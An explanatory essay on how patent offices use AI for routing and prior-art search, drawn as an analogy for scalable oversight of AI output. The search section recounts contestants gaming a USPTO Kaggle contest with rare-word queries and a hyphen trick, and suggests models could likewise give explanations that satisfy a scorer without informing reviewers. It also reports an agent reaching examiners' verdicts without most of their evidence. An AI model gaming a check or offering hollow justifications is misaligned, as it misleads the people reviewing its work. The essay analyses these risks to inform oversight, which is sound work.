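# What patent office automation teaches about using AI to check AI output at scale

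## Patent examination and the problem of checking AI output

A patent is a legal right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years. Applicants request one from a patent office, where an examiner, usually an engineer or scientist, decides whether the law allows it. The examiner rarely knows as much about the invention as its inventors and has a few working days to judge it. Several large patent offices now give their examiners AI tools.

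People working on AI safety face a similar problem. AI systems produce code, analysis and research faster than anyone can read it, and some of it is beyond the reader's competence. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker reviewers judge the work of more capable AI systems, usually with help from AI. Patent offices are a useful comparison because their examiners routinely judge large amounts of work by better-informed people under time pressure, and the offices have been adding AI to that process one step at a time.

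### From application to decision

An application consists mainly of a specification, which describes the invention and how to make and use it, and of claims. A claim is a numbered sentence that defines what the applicant wants to own. Here is an invented one:

*1. A fishing lure comprising a hollow floating body, a lamp inside the body, and a switch that turns on the lamp when the lure touches water.*

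Once the office has confirmed that the application is complete, a contractor classifies it by technology and it goes to a group of examiners who specialise in that field. *Patent Examination Process*, a chapter in the manual of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), sets the order of the next steps. The examiner reads the whole specification, works out what the inventor thinks the invention is, and breaks the claim into its elements, of which the lure has three. The examiner must give the words their broadest reasonable meaning, so "lamp" covers both bulbs and diodes even if the specification mentions only a red diode. Some words may not narrow a claim at all. If the applicant had written "a lure for use in catching trout", the examiner would have to decide whether "for use in catching trout" narrows the claim.

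The examiner then searches the prior art, which is everything made public before the filing date. USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* counts patents, printed publications, sales and public use anywhere in the world, with exceptions mainly for what the inventor disclosed in the year before filing. The search should also cover features that the specification describes and the applicant might reasonably claim later. If the lure's specification mentions that the lamp can blink, for example, the examiner should look for blinking lures now.

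After the search, the examiner applies four legal tests to the claim. Two depend mostly on the application itself. The eligibility test excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and a lure passes easily because it is a manufactured object. The clear disclosure test requires a claim precise enough to show the limits of what the applicant would own, and a specification that would let a skilled person build the lure without undue experimentation.

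The other two tests, novelty and non-obviousness, compare the claim with the prior art. Suppose the search has turned up two older patents. The examiner matches them to the claim element by element:

| Element of the claim | Patent A: a lure for night fishing | Patent B: a light for life jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow floating body of a lure | Yes | No |
| Lamp inside that body | Yes | No, the lamp sits in a clip-on case |
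| Switch that turns on the lamp on contact with water | No, the angler presses a button | Yes |

Neither patent defeats novelty. Under *In re Skvorecz* (2009), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, a single earlier reference must show every element of the claim. The elements must also be arranged as they are in the claim, so a tackle catalogue with a lit lure on one page and a water-activated torch on another would not defeat novelty. But the earlier document need only describe one version of the claimed thing, so an old lure with a green diode and a water switch would defeat a claim to a lure with any kind of lamp.

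Non-obviousness is harder to settle. The law asks whether the differences between the claim and the prior art would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill, a hypothetical worker who knows the field. USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* break this into three questions of fact: what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and how much skill is ordinary in the field. Patent A differs from the claim only in its switch, and patent B supplies that switch. Examiners may use patent B, even though it covers a life jacket and not fishing tackle, because it bears on the inventor's problem of making a lamp turn on by itself in water. A combination of known parts that do their known jobs with predictable results will probably count as obvious, but the examiner still has to explain why a lure designer would have swapped the switches. That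 explanation can rest partly on common sense if evidence and reasoning support it.

The examiner puts all this in an office action, a written decision on the application with reasons. The USPTO wants examiners to test every claim against every requirement and state all the grounds for rejection in the first office action. The applicant may then argue or amend. Suppose the lure's maker adds a fourth element to claim 1, requiring the lamp to blink faster as the lure moves faster. Neither older patent shows that. The examiner searches again, finds nothing closer and allows the claim. If the search had turned up something closer, the examiner would have issued a final rejection, and the applicant could have asked for further examination or appealed.

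### Two errors, and a search that can settle only one question

Suppose a Japanese angling magazine printed a drawing and building instructions for exactly this lure, including the blinking lamp, in 2003. The magazine is a decisive document, a piece of prior art that shows a claim is not new or is obvious. The examiner never saw it and made a wrong grant, which means allowing a claim that fails the law. A wrong rejection is the refusal of a claim that meets the law. The lamp in patent B came on when the wearer pulled a cord. If the examiner had misread that patent and refused the original claim because of it, and there was no better evidence against the claim, that would have been a wrong rejection.

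An examiner can prove that a patent claim is not new by finding a single document that discloses it, but cannot prove that a claim is new, because a search covers only a small part of everything ever made public. Under the World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, an examiner may stop searching on finding a document that clearly shows a lack of novelty in everything claimed. Otherwise, the examiner stops when the chance of finding more becomes very low for the effort needed. The European Patent Office likewise acknowledges in *Scope of the search* that a search "cannot always be 100% complete", because every retrieval system is imperfect.

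A little arithmetic shows how much an empty search is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a decisive document exists, and let *r* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that such a document exists is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

If *p* is one half and *r* is 80 percent, both invented values, there is still about a 17 percent chance that the claim is bad. Raising *r* to 95 percent lowers that chance to about 5 percent. A better search tool therefore reduces the doubt considerably but never removes it. However, nobody knows *r* for the case at hand. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search returns, so calculating it requires the full list of relevant documents, and an examiner who had that list would not need to search.

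Under the US novelty statute, a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" certain conditions hold. The USPTO interprets this in its guidance to mean that the office has the initial burden of justifying a rejection. An examiner who finds no reason to reject an application must allow it, so when a search misses relevant prior art, the usual result is a patent that should not have been granted.

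The contrast is clearest for novelty. Judging obviousness takes an argument as well as documents, and competent examiners may disagree about the argument. Even for novelty, a document is decisive only under a particular reading of the claim. But the asymmetry matters a great deal for anyone who relies on an AI assistant. If the assistant points to the 2003 magazine, the examiner can read the article and see whether it shows the lure. But when the assistant reports that nothing relevant exists, the examiner must either trust the report or repeat the search. Reviewers of AI output are often in the same position. One input that crashes a program proves the program faulty, but a thousand that run smoothly don't prove that the next one will. Formal mathematics avoids this problem where software can check every step of a proof, but much of what AI systems write can't be checked that way.

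### Who checks the examiner

The Government Accountability Office's *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit of the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes three checks on examiners' work. A primary examiner, one who has earned the authority to sign office actions, must approve a junior examiner's office action before it is issued. Primary examiners sign their own work, and their supervisors review at least two pieces of it per examiner each quarter. A separate quality assurance office audits a random sample of about 12,000 finished office actions a year, roughly 1 percent of the total, against the legal requirements. Most of primary examiners' own work therefore goes out without anyone else reviewing it.

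Applicants can appeal rejections to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO that is separate from the examining staff. Outsiders can use the board to challenge patents already granted. Federal courts also hear challenges to the office's decisions.

These outer layers are much better placed to catch wrong rejections than wrong grants. An applicant learns of a wrong rejection at once and has good reason to fight it. A wrong grant benefits the applicant, so it may stay hidden until someone the patent hurts is willing to pay for a challenge. Outsiders challenge fewer than 1 percent of patents before the board. Challengers can pay for a far longer search than the examiner had time for, so a document like the angling magazine tends to surface years late, when a company accused of infringement finds it.

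The USPTO employed 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year it received about 527,000 new applications, or about 59 per examiner, and granted about 365,000 patents. Examiners have little time for each application, about 20 hours on average. GAO says in one place that search can take about half of that time and in another that it takes about 40 percent of examiners' time. The hours vary with the technology and the examiner's seniority. One examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for a satellite communication system, while a more junior examiner might get 30.2 for the lure. The office uses similar factors to set each examiner's output goal.

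The material to search keeps growing. The USPTO had issued just under 9 million patents by the start of 2015 and more than 12 million by 2024, and examiners' searches can also extend to foreign patents, journals and magazines. Concern about the workload persists. Brachmann (2026), in *GAO Report*, covered a newer GAO audit, published in November 2026, under a headline warning that the office cannot sustain its goals for reducing the backlog if strain and departures among examiners continue.

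### Producer, reviewer, assistant

In AI oversight terms, the patent applicant is the producer of the work, the examiner is the reviewer, and the AI tool is the reviewer's assistant. Patent examination closely resembles AI oversight on the points that make oversight difficult. The producer knows the work better than the reviewer, has spent longer on it, and gains from approval whether or not the work deserves it. The reviewer is generally competent but may still be outmatched on a particular case. One examiner told GAO that technologies such as CRISPR and mRNA, now important in the field, were not prevalent when the examiner earned their degree. The assistant leaves the decision to the examiner, so its value depends on whether a hurried person can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

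Patent applicants must list earlier patents relevant to their claims, so they supply part of the evidence against their own applications. A developer who asks a model to report the weak points in its own answer hopes to get similar evidence. In both cases, the list may be incomplete because it comes from the party whose work is being checked.

### Where patent offices use AI

Patent offices use AI for some steps of examination and hardly at all for others. At the USPTO, software helps sort applications and route them to examiners, and search is the step where AI is now compulsory. Since 24 October 2025, examiners have had to run a tool named Similarity Search on every application for a plant patent or a utility patent (the ordinary kind, which would cover a lure) and put the query and its results on file (Hanlon, 2025, *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP*). Similarity search generally ranks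 documents by a model's estimate of how close their content is to the application. The USPTO's version uses text the examiner selects from the application and its classification codes to return a list of similar patent documents from the United States and abroad. The angling magazine would not be on the list because the tool covers only patent documents.

The same office has tried giving such help to the producer, in this case the patent applicant. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) describes a pilot that opened in October 2025. Applicants who paid a fee of up to $450 could receive an AI-ranked list of up to ten documents before an examiner took up the case. The office planned to accept petitions until April 2026, or until about 1,600 applications had joined. One aim, according to the USPTO notice, was to learn how an early search report affects what applicants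 do next.

The USPTO's plans for AI go beyond search. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, quoted Barry Schindler, the acting Commissioner for Patents, as saying in October 2026 that AI agents used by examiners could shorten the review process to one year. The European Patent Office and the Japan Patent Office also use machine learning to classify applications and to search, and WIPO supplies national offices with translation and classification software.

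## Automatic sorting of applications to examiners

A patent office assigns applications to examiners by technology, using classification symbols, which are codes from a shared catalogue of technical subjects. The American and European offices share the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a tree of about 250,000 symbols according to Klenner-Bajaja's *AI applied to Classification Use Cases at the European Patent Office*. A fishing lure with a lamp inside would get one symbol for artificial bait and perhaps another for lighting. The symbols also help later examiners find the document, and at the USPTO they help determine how much time the examiner gets for the application.

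### From text to examiner

At the USPTO, a contractor reads the application and assigns the symbols. Only symbols for something the applicant claims affect routing, and these carry a mark called a C-star. If the lure's specification describes a battery charger that no claim mentions, the charger's symbol doesn't affect which examiner gets the case.

An algorithm then compares the C-star symbols with the applications each examiner has handled before. In Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*, Drew Hirshfeld, then Commissioner for Patents, described the plan as building a technological profile of every examiner. An examiner who has handled many applications for lures and reels would rank high for the new lure. The algorithm also weighs other factors, such as the application's age.

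An examiner who receives the wrong case can challenge its C-stars. A supervisor decides, sometimes after asking a classification specialist, and changing the C-stars can move the application to another examiner. If the examiner keeps the case, it becomes part of their record. A lure examiner who once handled a surgical lamp may therefore start to receive more surgical lamp applications.

### What went wrong after October 2020

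The USPTO began routing applications by Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) in October 2020. Some examiners complained that they were getting cases they were not qualified to examine and that challenges took too much of their time. The office paused the change in August 2022. *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the U.S. Department of Commerce, the USPTO's parent department, concluded that neither classification nor routing was effective. By then the USPTO had returned to an older national classification that it no longer updated for new technology. The auditors estimated that paying contractors to keep assigning the old symbols would cost between $3.8 million and $20.1 million from March 2021 to February 2027.

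Part of the trouble came from the design of the routing. The office wanted to get the right case to the right examiner, preserve expertise, reproduce the old system's assignments, and shrink the backlog of applications more than 14 months old. These aims can conflict, for instance when the best-qualified examiner has a full docket and a less qualified one is free to take an old case. The office had no measure for the first aim. One official told the auditors that success is evident when an examiner doesn't try to have the application rerouted. Officials cited the fact that examiners were receiving cases in new areas as proof that the system preserved expertise, but some supervisors and examiners blamed those assignments for a loss of expertise. Three months before the launch, a reorganisation had also split responsibility for the project among four deputy commissioners.

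The two firms contracted to classify new applications were a separate problem. Their contracts allowed an error rate of 10 percent, but they averaged 19 and 27 percent from March 2021 to December 2022, and both were near 30 percent in the last month. The USPTO accepted the work anyway to avoid delaying examination, and in 2021 it rated both firms' quality "very good". Even a perfect matching algorithm would have misrouted some applications with inputs like these. But not every wrong symbol misroutes an application, since a fishing lure with the wrong tackle symbol will probably still reach a tackle examiner.

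None of this shows that machine learning failed. The audit does not mention AI, and it describes the routing system only as an algorithm that weighs several factors. The contractors may have used AI. Serco had classified applications for the office since 2006. When it announced that it had processed its four-millionth application (Serco, 2018), the trade news site ExecutiveBiz reported that the company used AI tools and had a quality measure above 95 percent. That figure is the company's own and predates the period above. The audit does not name the two contractors or explain how they produced their symbols, so it does not show how much of the error came from software.

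The USPTO has since adopted its own machine classification. *USPTO Hour Artificial Intelligence* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic CPC classification of new applications among the office's current tools but gives no accuracy figure.

The Inspector General made seven recommendations, four of them about the contracts. Two others would require examiners and supervisors to explain their side of a challenge and look at earlier challenges to the same application. The last was to create a routing plan with named leaders, measurable goals and deadlines. The USPTO agreed to all seven. According to GAO, the USPTO had fully carried out two by October 2023 and planned to finish the rest by July 2024. But officials were still exploring a new routing system when GAO reported in 2025.

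### Errors that stay in the files

Examiners are responsible for correcting classification symbols before a patent issues, but any error they miss goes into the search files and can affect later searches. Suppose a contractor files the lit lure under lights for life jackets and nobody notices. Years later, an examiner reviewing a similar lure searches under artificial bait and doesn't find it, while another searching life jacket lights has to read past it. GAO describes both effects, which predate the 2020 algorithm. In GAO's 2016 survey, 75 percent of examiners had encountered misclassified applications, and 76 percent said misclassification made a thorough search harder.

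When a document has the wrong classification code, later searches are more likely to miss it, and examiners get no warning. AI search may avoid some of these misses because it can find a misclassified document from its wording. But the USPTO's similarity search also relies on classification codes, so a wrong one can skew the results. The automated preliminary search in IP Australia's *Australia Written Statement* builds its queries from classification codes and the names of applicants and inventors.

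When the catalogue changes to keep up with technology, old documents need new classification symbols. Four contractors reclassified these documents for the USPTO, with average error rates between 11.9 and 28.2 percent. The office did reject bad batches of this work. On a third of the projects it rejected and reinspected work at least five times, and 22 percent of projects finished late.

The European Patent Office uses AI for part of the same job. An examiner trains a model on about ten examples for each new symbol. The model suggests symbols for the remaining documents and selects its best batch, and the examiner checks a sample of that batch. If the sample is good enough, the software reclassifies the batch, and the results are added to the training data for the next round. This saves a lot of labour at an office that reclassifies 100,000 to 200,000 documents a year. However, errors that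 aren't caught in the sample also end up in the training data for the next version of the model.

### How accurate machine sorting is

The EPO has worked on automatic routing for more than two decades. *Automatic categorisation applications at the European patent office* (Krier and Zaccà, 2002) describes its first major use of language processing, which roughly classified new applications so that they would reach the right examiners. Routing needs less precision than full classification. Under the EPO's *Preclassification (for file routing and distribution)*, a quick look at the abstract and the independent claims is enough.

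The current model was trained on several hundred thousand applications that the EPO had already sorted, and it chooses among about 1,400 teams. Held (2024), in *AI-Supported Classification*, reported that files reached the appropriate directorate 90 percent of the time, with AI routing 90 percent of files and people routing the rest. Held (2025), in *CPC and Artificial Intelligence at the EPO*, reported the same accuracy, but AI was now in use for all search files, with staff stepping in for re-routing and complex cases. Held does not explain what makes a case complex enough for a person. A directorate is a larger unit than a team, so the share of files that reach the right team is probably lower than 90 percent.

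Detailed symbols are much harder to predict. For about 80 percent of the past applications in the EPO's tests, the model's first five suggestions included at least one symbol that an examiner had assigned. Its first ten included, on average, about half of the symbols that examiners had assigned. That is a strong result with 117,000 symbols to choose from, but the other half would still be missing, so the EPO's tool shows the suggestions to examiners, who accept or delete them.

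Some applications have no single right place. *AI applied to classification use cases* (Klenner-Bajaja, 2022) describes an application that involved both X-ray imaging and remote-controlled aircraft. The model scored the imaging group at 0.98, an unmanned aircraft group at 0.94 and a vehicle control group at 0.82. Even if all three are right, the office still has to find somebody who understands them. Australia's office sends mixed cases to several technology sections in parallel, and a section can pass a case on, according to IP Australia's *Annual Technical Report on Patent Information Activities in 2023*.

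The EPO plans to reduce human classification further. Its target is for 90 percent of classification tasks to need no human work by 2028, according to a staff committee text reposted by Techrights (2025), an advocacy site. The committee had polled the office's classification experts, and about 68 percent of the 247 who answered were dissatisfied with the quality of the AI's work. The committee opposes the plan, the experts who answered may be unusually unhappy, and the poll measured dissatisfaction rather than errors. Still, these experts are well placed to notice errors. The committee also doubted that the remaining 10 percent of tasks would supply enough new human-classified examples to train future models.

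Other offices have published less about accuracy. IP Australia uses machine learning to allocate applications across hundreds of technology groups, which examiners used to do by hand. WIPO's *Report adopted by the Committee of Experts* (2026) describes Korean tools that combine machine recommendations with context from experts, who then validate the results. It also describes a Japanese system that generates and assigns its own search indexes. Neither the report nor the account of IP Australia's system gives an accuracy figure. The national officials on WIPO's committee agreed that AI should assist with classification and that human expertise should stay central to decisions.

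### The cost of sending a case back

The table covers a hypothetical office that receives 475,000 applications a year, somewhat fewer than the USPTO does. It shows how many would end up with the wrong examiner at two invented accuracy levels, depending on how many misrouted cases examiners send back. It assumes that every returned case then reaches the right examiner.

| Share routed correctly | Misrouted at first | Still misrouted if examiners return half | Still misrouted if they return nine in ten |
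|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 47,500 | 23,750 | 4,750 |
| 95 percent | 23,750 | 11,875 | 2,375 |

If a model sorts 90 percent of applications correctly and examiners return half of the mistakes, 5 percent stay with the wrong examiner, the same share as when a model sorts 95 percent correctly and examiners return none. Making returns easy can therefore help as much as halving the model's error rate, and it may cost much less.

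The USPTO made it hard for examiners to return applications on unfamiliar subject matter. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, examiners reported that they were responsible for getting these applications reassigned, and that the process took so long it deterred them from trying. They often examined the applications anyway. One examiner told GAO that reassignment meant jumping through "many hoops" with no guarantee of success. Examiners in most of GAO's focus groups said they had to teach themselves the new technology.

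Examiners who did object could wait a long time for an answer. The Inspector General reviewed 87,384 challenged items, mostly requests to add or remove symbols, from 886 examiners. The auditors had picked groups with many challenges, so the results don't represent the whole office. Examiners didn't explain 8,580 of these items, and supervisors denied 5,899 without explanation. In the 17 applications with more than four challenges each, an average of 399 days passed between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last. Some symbols were removed and then added back, and some applications returned to an examiner who had already had them. In 2022 the office began sending any fourth challenge to a senior specialist and barring any after that.

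These findings undermine the official's test of success, which was that examiners don't try to have their cases rerouted. If challenging a routing were so tedious that nobody did it, the system could pass that test even if it routed cases badly. A better test would be to ask specialists whether each case in a random sample had reached a suitable examiner.

Anyone who distributes AI output among human reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose software assigns AI-written code to engineers, and an engineer who builds web pages receives a change to an encryption library. The engineer can spend an hour getting it reassigned, or ask an AI assistant whether the change looks safe and approve it. The second option is tempting, and this engineer is poorly equipped to notice what the assistant has missed. Domain expertise matters even more if the producer has written the work to steer the assistant's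 search. Neither audit measured how much misassigned examiners rely on AI, but in patent search one wrong classification symbol can send the case to the wrong person and also distort the AI search that person then relies on.

The EPO Staff Committee argues that when nobody systematically reviews the intermediate steps, AI influences the final decision even if a human makes it. Routing is one of those steps, and the reviewer who receives the case is usually the first person who can see a routing mistake. Reviewers are more likely to report it if returning the case takes a minute and the time they have already spent on it still counts toward their output.

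## AI search for earlier inventions, and whether it finds better evidence

Once an application reaches an examiner, the result depends heavily on the search. AI search should therefore be judged by whether it helps examiners find documents they would otherwise miss. Patent offices have published plenty about how often examiners use AI search, but very little about whether it helps them find such documents.

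### From text to a ranked list

Similarity search usually takes four steps. First, a language model converts every document in the collection into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. The model has learned from examples to give related texts similar vectors. The USPTO trained the models for ASAP!, its pilot programme for applicants, on patent texts, classification codes, citations between documents and people's ratings of how similar two documents are. Second, the model converts the application, or a passage from it, in the same way.

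In the third step, the software compares the application's vector with those of the older documents. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of vector *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only three numbers: (2, 2, 1) for the new lit fishing lure, (2, 1, 2) for the older lure for night fishing, and (0, 3, 4) for the life jacket light. The two lures would score (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3), or 0.89. The new lure and the life jacket light would score (0 + 6 + 4) / (3 × 5), or 0.67. The software then sorts the documents by score and shows the examiner the top of the list.

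This method can match texts that share hardly any words. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which other patents describe as "inductive charging" or "resonant coupling". Inventors may vary their terms on purpose to set an invention apart from older ones.

But a high score only means that two texts are similar, while the legal test is whether the older documents show the elements of the claim. The life jacket light matters to the lure application because of its water switch, but most of that document is about life jackets, so it could rank below dozens of lures that have no such switch. The software also returns the nearest documents it has even when nothing relevant exists, and the examiner has to read them to learn that none is close enough.

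Researchers judge such a list by its recall at *k*, which counts only the first *k* results:

R@*k* = relevant documents in the first *k* results / all relevant documents

Suppose four documents are relevant to the lure, and a tool ranks them 2nd, 7th, 15th and 60th. Recall at 10 is 50 percent, recall at 20 is 75 percent, and recall at 100 is 100 percent. But an examiner who read all 100 results would go through 96 irrelevant documents. Low recall does no harm, though, if the document ranked 2nd already shows every element of the claim.

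### Queries that a person can read

The older method is Boolean search, in which the examiner joins words with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. A query for the lure might be *(lure OR bait) AND (lamp OR diode) AND (water NEAR switch)*, where NEAR means the two words must be close together. The software returns exactly the documents that match. A colleague can read the query and notice that it leaves out the word "light", and can also rerun it on the same collection and get the same result.

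Nobody can check a vector that way. An office can keep the input text and the ranked list, as the USPTO does, but these don't show why one document came 3rd and another 300th. The ranking may also change when the office updates the model.

The USPTO tried to combine the strengths of both methods in a public contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. For each of about 13 million patent documents, it gave contestants the 50 documents that an AI model ranked as most similar. Contestants had to write software that turned such a list into a Boolean query that would retrieve the same documents, using at most 50 words and operators. An examiner could then have read the query to see what the documents had in common.

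The best team scored 99.89 out of 100, but Chikkamath and colleagues found that the top teams had largely gamed the contest. The teams knew all the answers in advance, so they could search the data for odd word combinations that occur in only one patent and string about 25 of them together. One combination depended on the word "lumos", which appears only once in the patent it retrieves. Contestants also got around the length limit by replacing spaces with hyphens, so the software counted a long query as a single word. When Chikkamath and colleagues reran the sixth-place team's method, it scored 73 on the search engine used in the contest and 15 on another.

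These queries retrieved the right documents but explained nothing. The same could happen when someone asks a model to justify its answers to a human reviewer. If the score depends only on whether the explanation leads back to the answer, it doesn't reward the model for making the explanation informative.

### What the offices have built

| Tool | What the search starts from | What it returns | Who sees the list first |
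|---|---|---|---|
| More Like This Document (USPTO) | A document the examiner has already found | Similar patent documents | Examiner |
| Similarity Search (USPTO) | Text from the application | A ranked list of patent documents | Examiner |
| ASAP! (USPTO pilot) | The application's text and classification codes | A ranked list of up to ten patent documents | Applicant |
| PreSearch (EPO) | The application | One ranked list of patents and other literature from several search methods | Examiner |

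The USPTO began giving some examiners the More Like This Document tool in March 2020, according to IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025). A Commerce Department audit dates its deployment to October 2021. The tool needs a document to start from, so it is best suited to extending a search that has already gone well. If that document is unhelpful, the tool will probably return more like it.

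Similarity Search followed in September 2022 and doesn't need an anchor. In *Another USPTO AI-assisted examination tool ready for prime time*, the USPTO says examiners can emphasise parts of the application and run the search again after the applicant amends it. An examiner could raise the rank of the life jacket light by emphasising the passage about the water switch.

Both tools work from text, so they may miss an older document that shows the important feature only in a drawing. In 2025 the USPTO introduced an image search called DesignVision, but only for design patents, which protect how a product looks. *USPTO Explores AI-Powered Image Search to Improve Patent Reviews* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that the office was looking for image search tools that would also cover utility patents.

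The EPO's PreSearch combines several "providers" that search in different ways, as Aledo Lopez describes in *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*. Some collect documents that the applicant or other patent offices have cited, and others look for distinctive words. The AI providers compare vectors, follow chains of citations, and use a language model to generate search terms from the claims. PreSearch merges the results into one ranked list. The EPO machine-translates documents into English before making vectors, so Japanese and German texts on the same subject should end up close together. Examiners can still write their own queries in ANSERA, the EPO's general search software.

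Unlike the USPTO's tools, PreSearch also covers literature other than patents, so it could find something like the 2003 angling magazine if the EPO had a copy. Aledo Lopez, the EPO's chief operating officer, credits AI with broader coverage and better citations but gives no figures for either.

Offices also disagree about whether to use names in searches. The USPTO keeps the names of applicants, inventors and owners out of the training data for its ASAP! models, to avoid bias. IP Australia's preliminary search does use names, which is a sensible way to catch inventors who have already published their own idea, but it won't find the same idea published by someone else.

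### Heavy use and unknown benefit

By September 2023 examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with the USPTO's AI search features, but GAO found that the office had not assessed whether the features helped them find more appropriate prior art. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) quoted Greg Vidovich, then acting deputy commissioner for patents, as saying that examiners had used the office's search tool almost 850,000 times in the year to February 2025. It is unclear whether this count covers only the AI features.

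Usage figures have become even less informative since October 2025, when the USPTO made Similarity Search compulsory. The office receives about half a million new applications a year, so the rule alone should produce about that many queries, even if no examiner finds them useful.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the USPTO judged its tools. The USPTO had spent about $71.5 million on the AI search tool by July 2024. It tracked how many examiners used the tool but not whether their searches improved. One official told the auditors that the USPTO had broadly defined success as implementing the tool. The director at the time had ordered the tool on a short schedule, and the USPTO did not ask examiners for their views before developing it.

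The USPTO had no measurements to support its claim to GAO that AI strengthens the search and makes up for some of the pressure on examiners' time, though the claim may be true. The office agreed with the Inspector General that it should set measurable objectives, and an official said it had begun to collect data on whether the tool makes searches more comprehensive and reduces rework. In November 2025, GAO's recommendation that the office evaluate such initiatives was still open.

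In a USPTO survey in fiscal year 2024, 46 percent of examiners were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior art search tools. That figure covers all search tools, including those that don't use AI, and many of the complaints GAO heard were about crashes and buttons that stopped working. In the office's 2023 surveys, examiners specifically criticized the available AI tools, saying that they prolonged examination and were not yet useful.

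The Inspector General ran its own survey in August 2024. Among respondents who had used the tools, 40 percent were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36 percent with Similarity Search. Some of the others may have been neutral rather than dissatisfied. Only 1,822 of 8,805 examiners answered, so these figures may not represent the rest. All of these surveys predate the rule that made Similarity Search compulsory, and the tools may have improved since then.

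Reading an AI list on top of the usual search takes an examiner longer, but it may be worth the time if the list contains a decisive document in one case out of 20. The examiner mainly notices the other 19 cases, so satisfaction is a poor measure of this benefit. Satisfaction could also overstate a tool's value if examiners like it because it gives them an excuse to stop searching early.

*Patent Examiner AI Searches* (2025), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, reports that Jamie Holcombe, the USPTO's chief information officer, said 30 percent of references result from Similarity Search. This figure comes closer to measuring what the tool contributes, but the article doesn't explain how it was estimated. Even if it is correct, examiners might have found many of the same documents by other means, and some references only provide background. The figure that matters is the share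 of rejections that rest on a document the examiner would otherwise have missed. Outsiders can't estimate this by testing the tool because the USPTO hasn't released it, although the Inspector General noted that the law requires the office to make its search systems publicly available.

### The pilot that few applicants joined

ASAP! was a chance to learn more. Applicants who received a list didn't have to reply, but they could narrow their claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back. If the list included the old lure for night fishing, our inventor might add the blinking lamp to the claim right away and save the examiner a round of rejection.

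Few applicants took up the offer. By mid-April 2026, six months into the pilot, the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). It had already waived the fee for petitions filed from 23 March and doubled its target from 1,600 applications to at least 3,200, so the petitions received amounted to about 5 percent of the new target. In a notice that April, the USPTO (2026) repeated that target and moved the deadline from 20 April to 1 June. The pilot has since closed, but in late November 2026 its web page gave neither a final count nor any results.

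Applicants had to file the petition on the same day as the application, before they could see a list, so the low numbers don't show that the lists were bad. Some applicants may also not have wanted unfavorable prior art on the record so early.

The office planned mainly to evaluate what applicants do with the list, what they think of it, and whether the office could produce such lists at scale. None of this would show whether the list contained the best prior art. But each list goes into the application file, which normally becomes public, so outsiders will then be able to compare what the AI found with what the examiner later cited. The comparison will be imperfect, because the examiner can see the list too and the applicants volunteered.

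### How much the tools find in tests

Without data from inside the offices, the best evidence on how well AI search works comes from benchmarks. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 real US applications and a collection of about 1 million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. It scores search methods on how well they find the documents the examiner cited in the first office action, which include about three patents per application. The table shows recall for these patents.

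| Search method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words and gives more weight to rare ones | 12.8% | 23.9% |
| BGE-M3, a general-purpose vector model | 16.0% | 31.9% |
| PatEmbed-Large, a vector model specialised for patents | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| An AI agent using Claude Opus 5 | 19.3% | 45.7% |

The best vector model finds nearly twice as many of the cited patents as word matching does. In the earlier CLEF-IP evaluations, a European patent search series that began in 2009, word matching combined with classification codes was hard to beat. Even PatEmbed-Large leaves more than three quarters of the cited patents out of its first ten results, and an ASAP! list has at most ten. The USPTO's own models were not in the test and may do better. But the benchmark's collection makes searching easier than in real examination. The researchers made sure it contained every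 cited document, and it is less than a tenth the size of the USPTO's own stock of patents.

The AI agents in the test could write their own queries, use several search methods, open documents and draft an office action. The most successful agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 48.7 percent of the cited patents in its searches, opened 35.6 percent, and relied on 32.4 percent in its office action. It therefore did not use about a third of the cited patents it found, mostly because it never opened them. The search results showed only titles and abstracts, so a hurried human could easily make the same mistake.

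The same agent agreed with the examiner's decision in 87 percent of cases. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed in 87.6 percent, although it relied on only 19.5 percent of the patents the examiner cited. An agent can evidently reach the examiner's verdict without most of the examiner's evidence. Evaluating an AI reviewer only by its verdicts is therefore risky, because it may reach the right ones for the wrong reasons and may then be less accurate on different kinds of cases.

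Wang and colleagues also restricted the agents to a single search method. A small model they had trained for patent search found 25 percent of the cited patents with Boolean search alone, 37 percent with vector search alone, and 39 percent with Boolean search, vector search and word matching together. The model wrote its own Boolean queries, and an experienced examiner may write much better ones. Still, the result suggests that the methods find somewhat different documents, which supports the EPO's decision to merge several of them.

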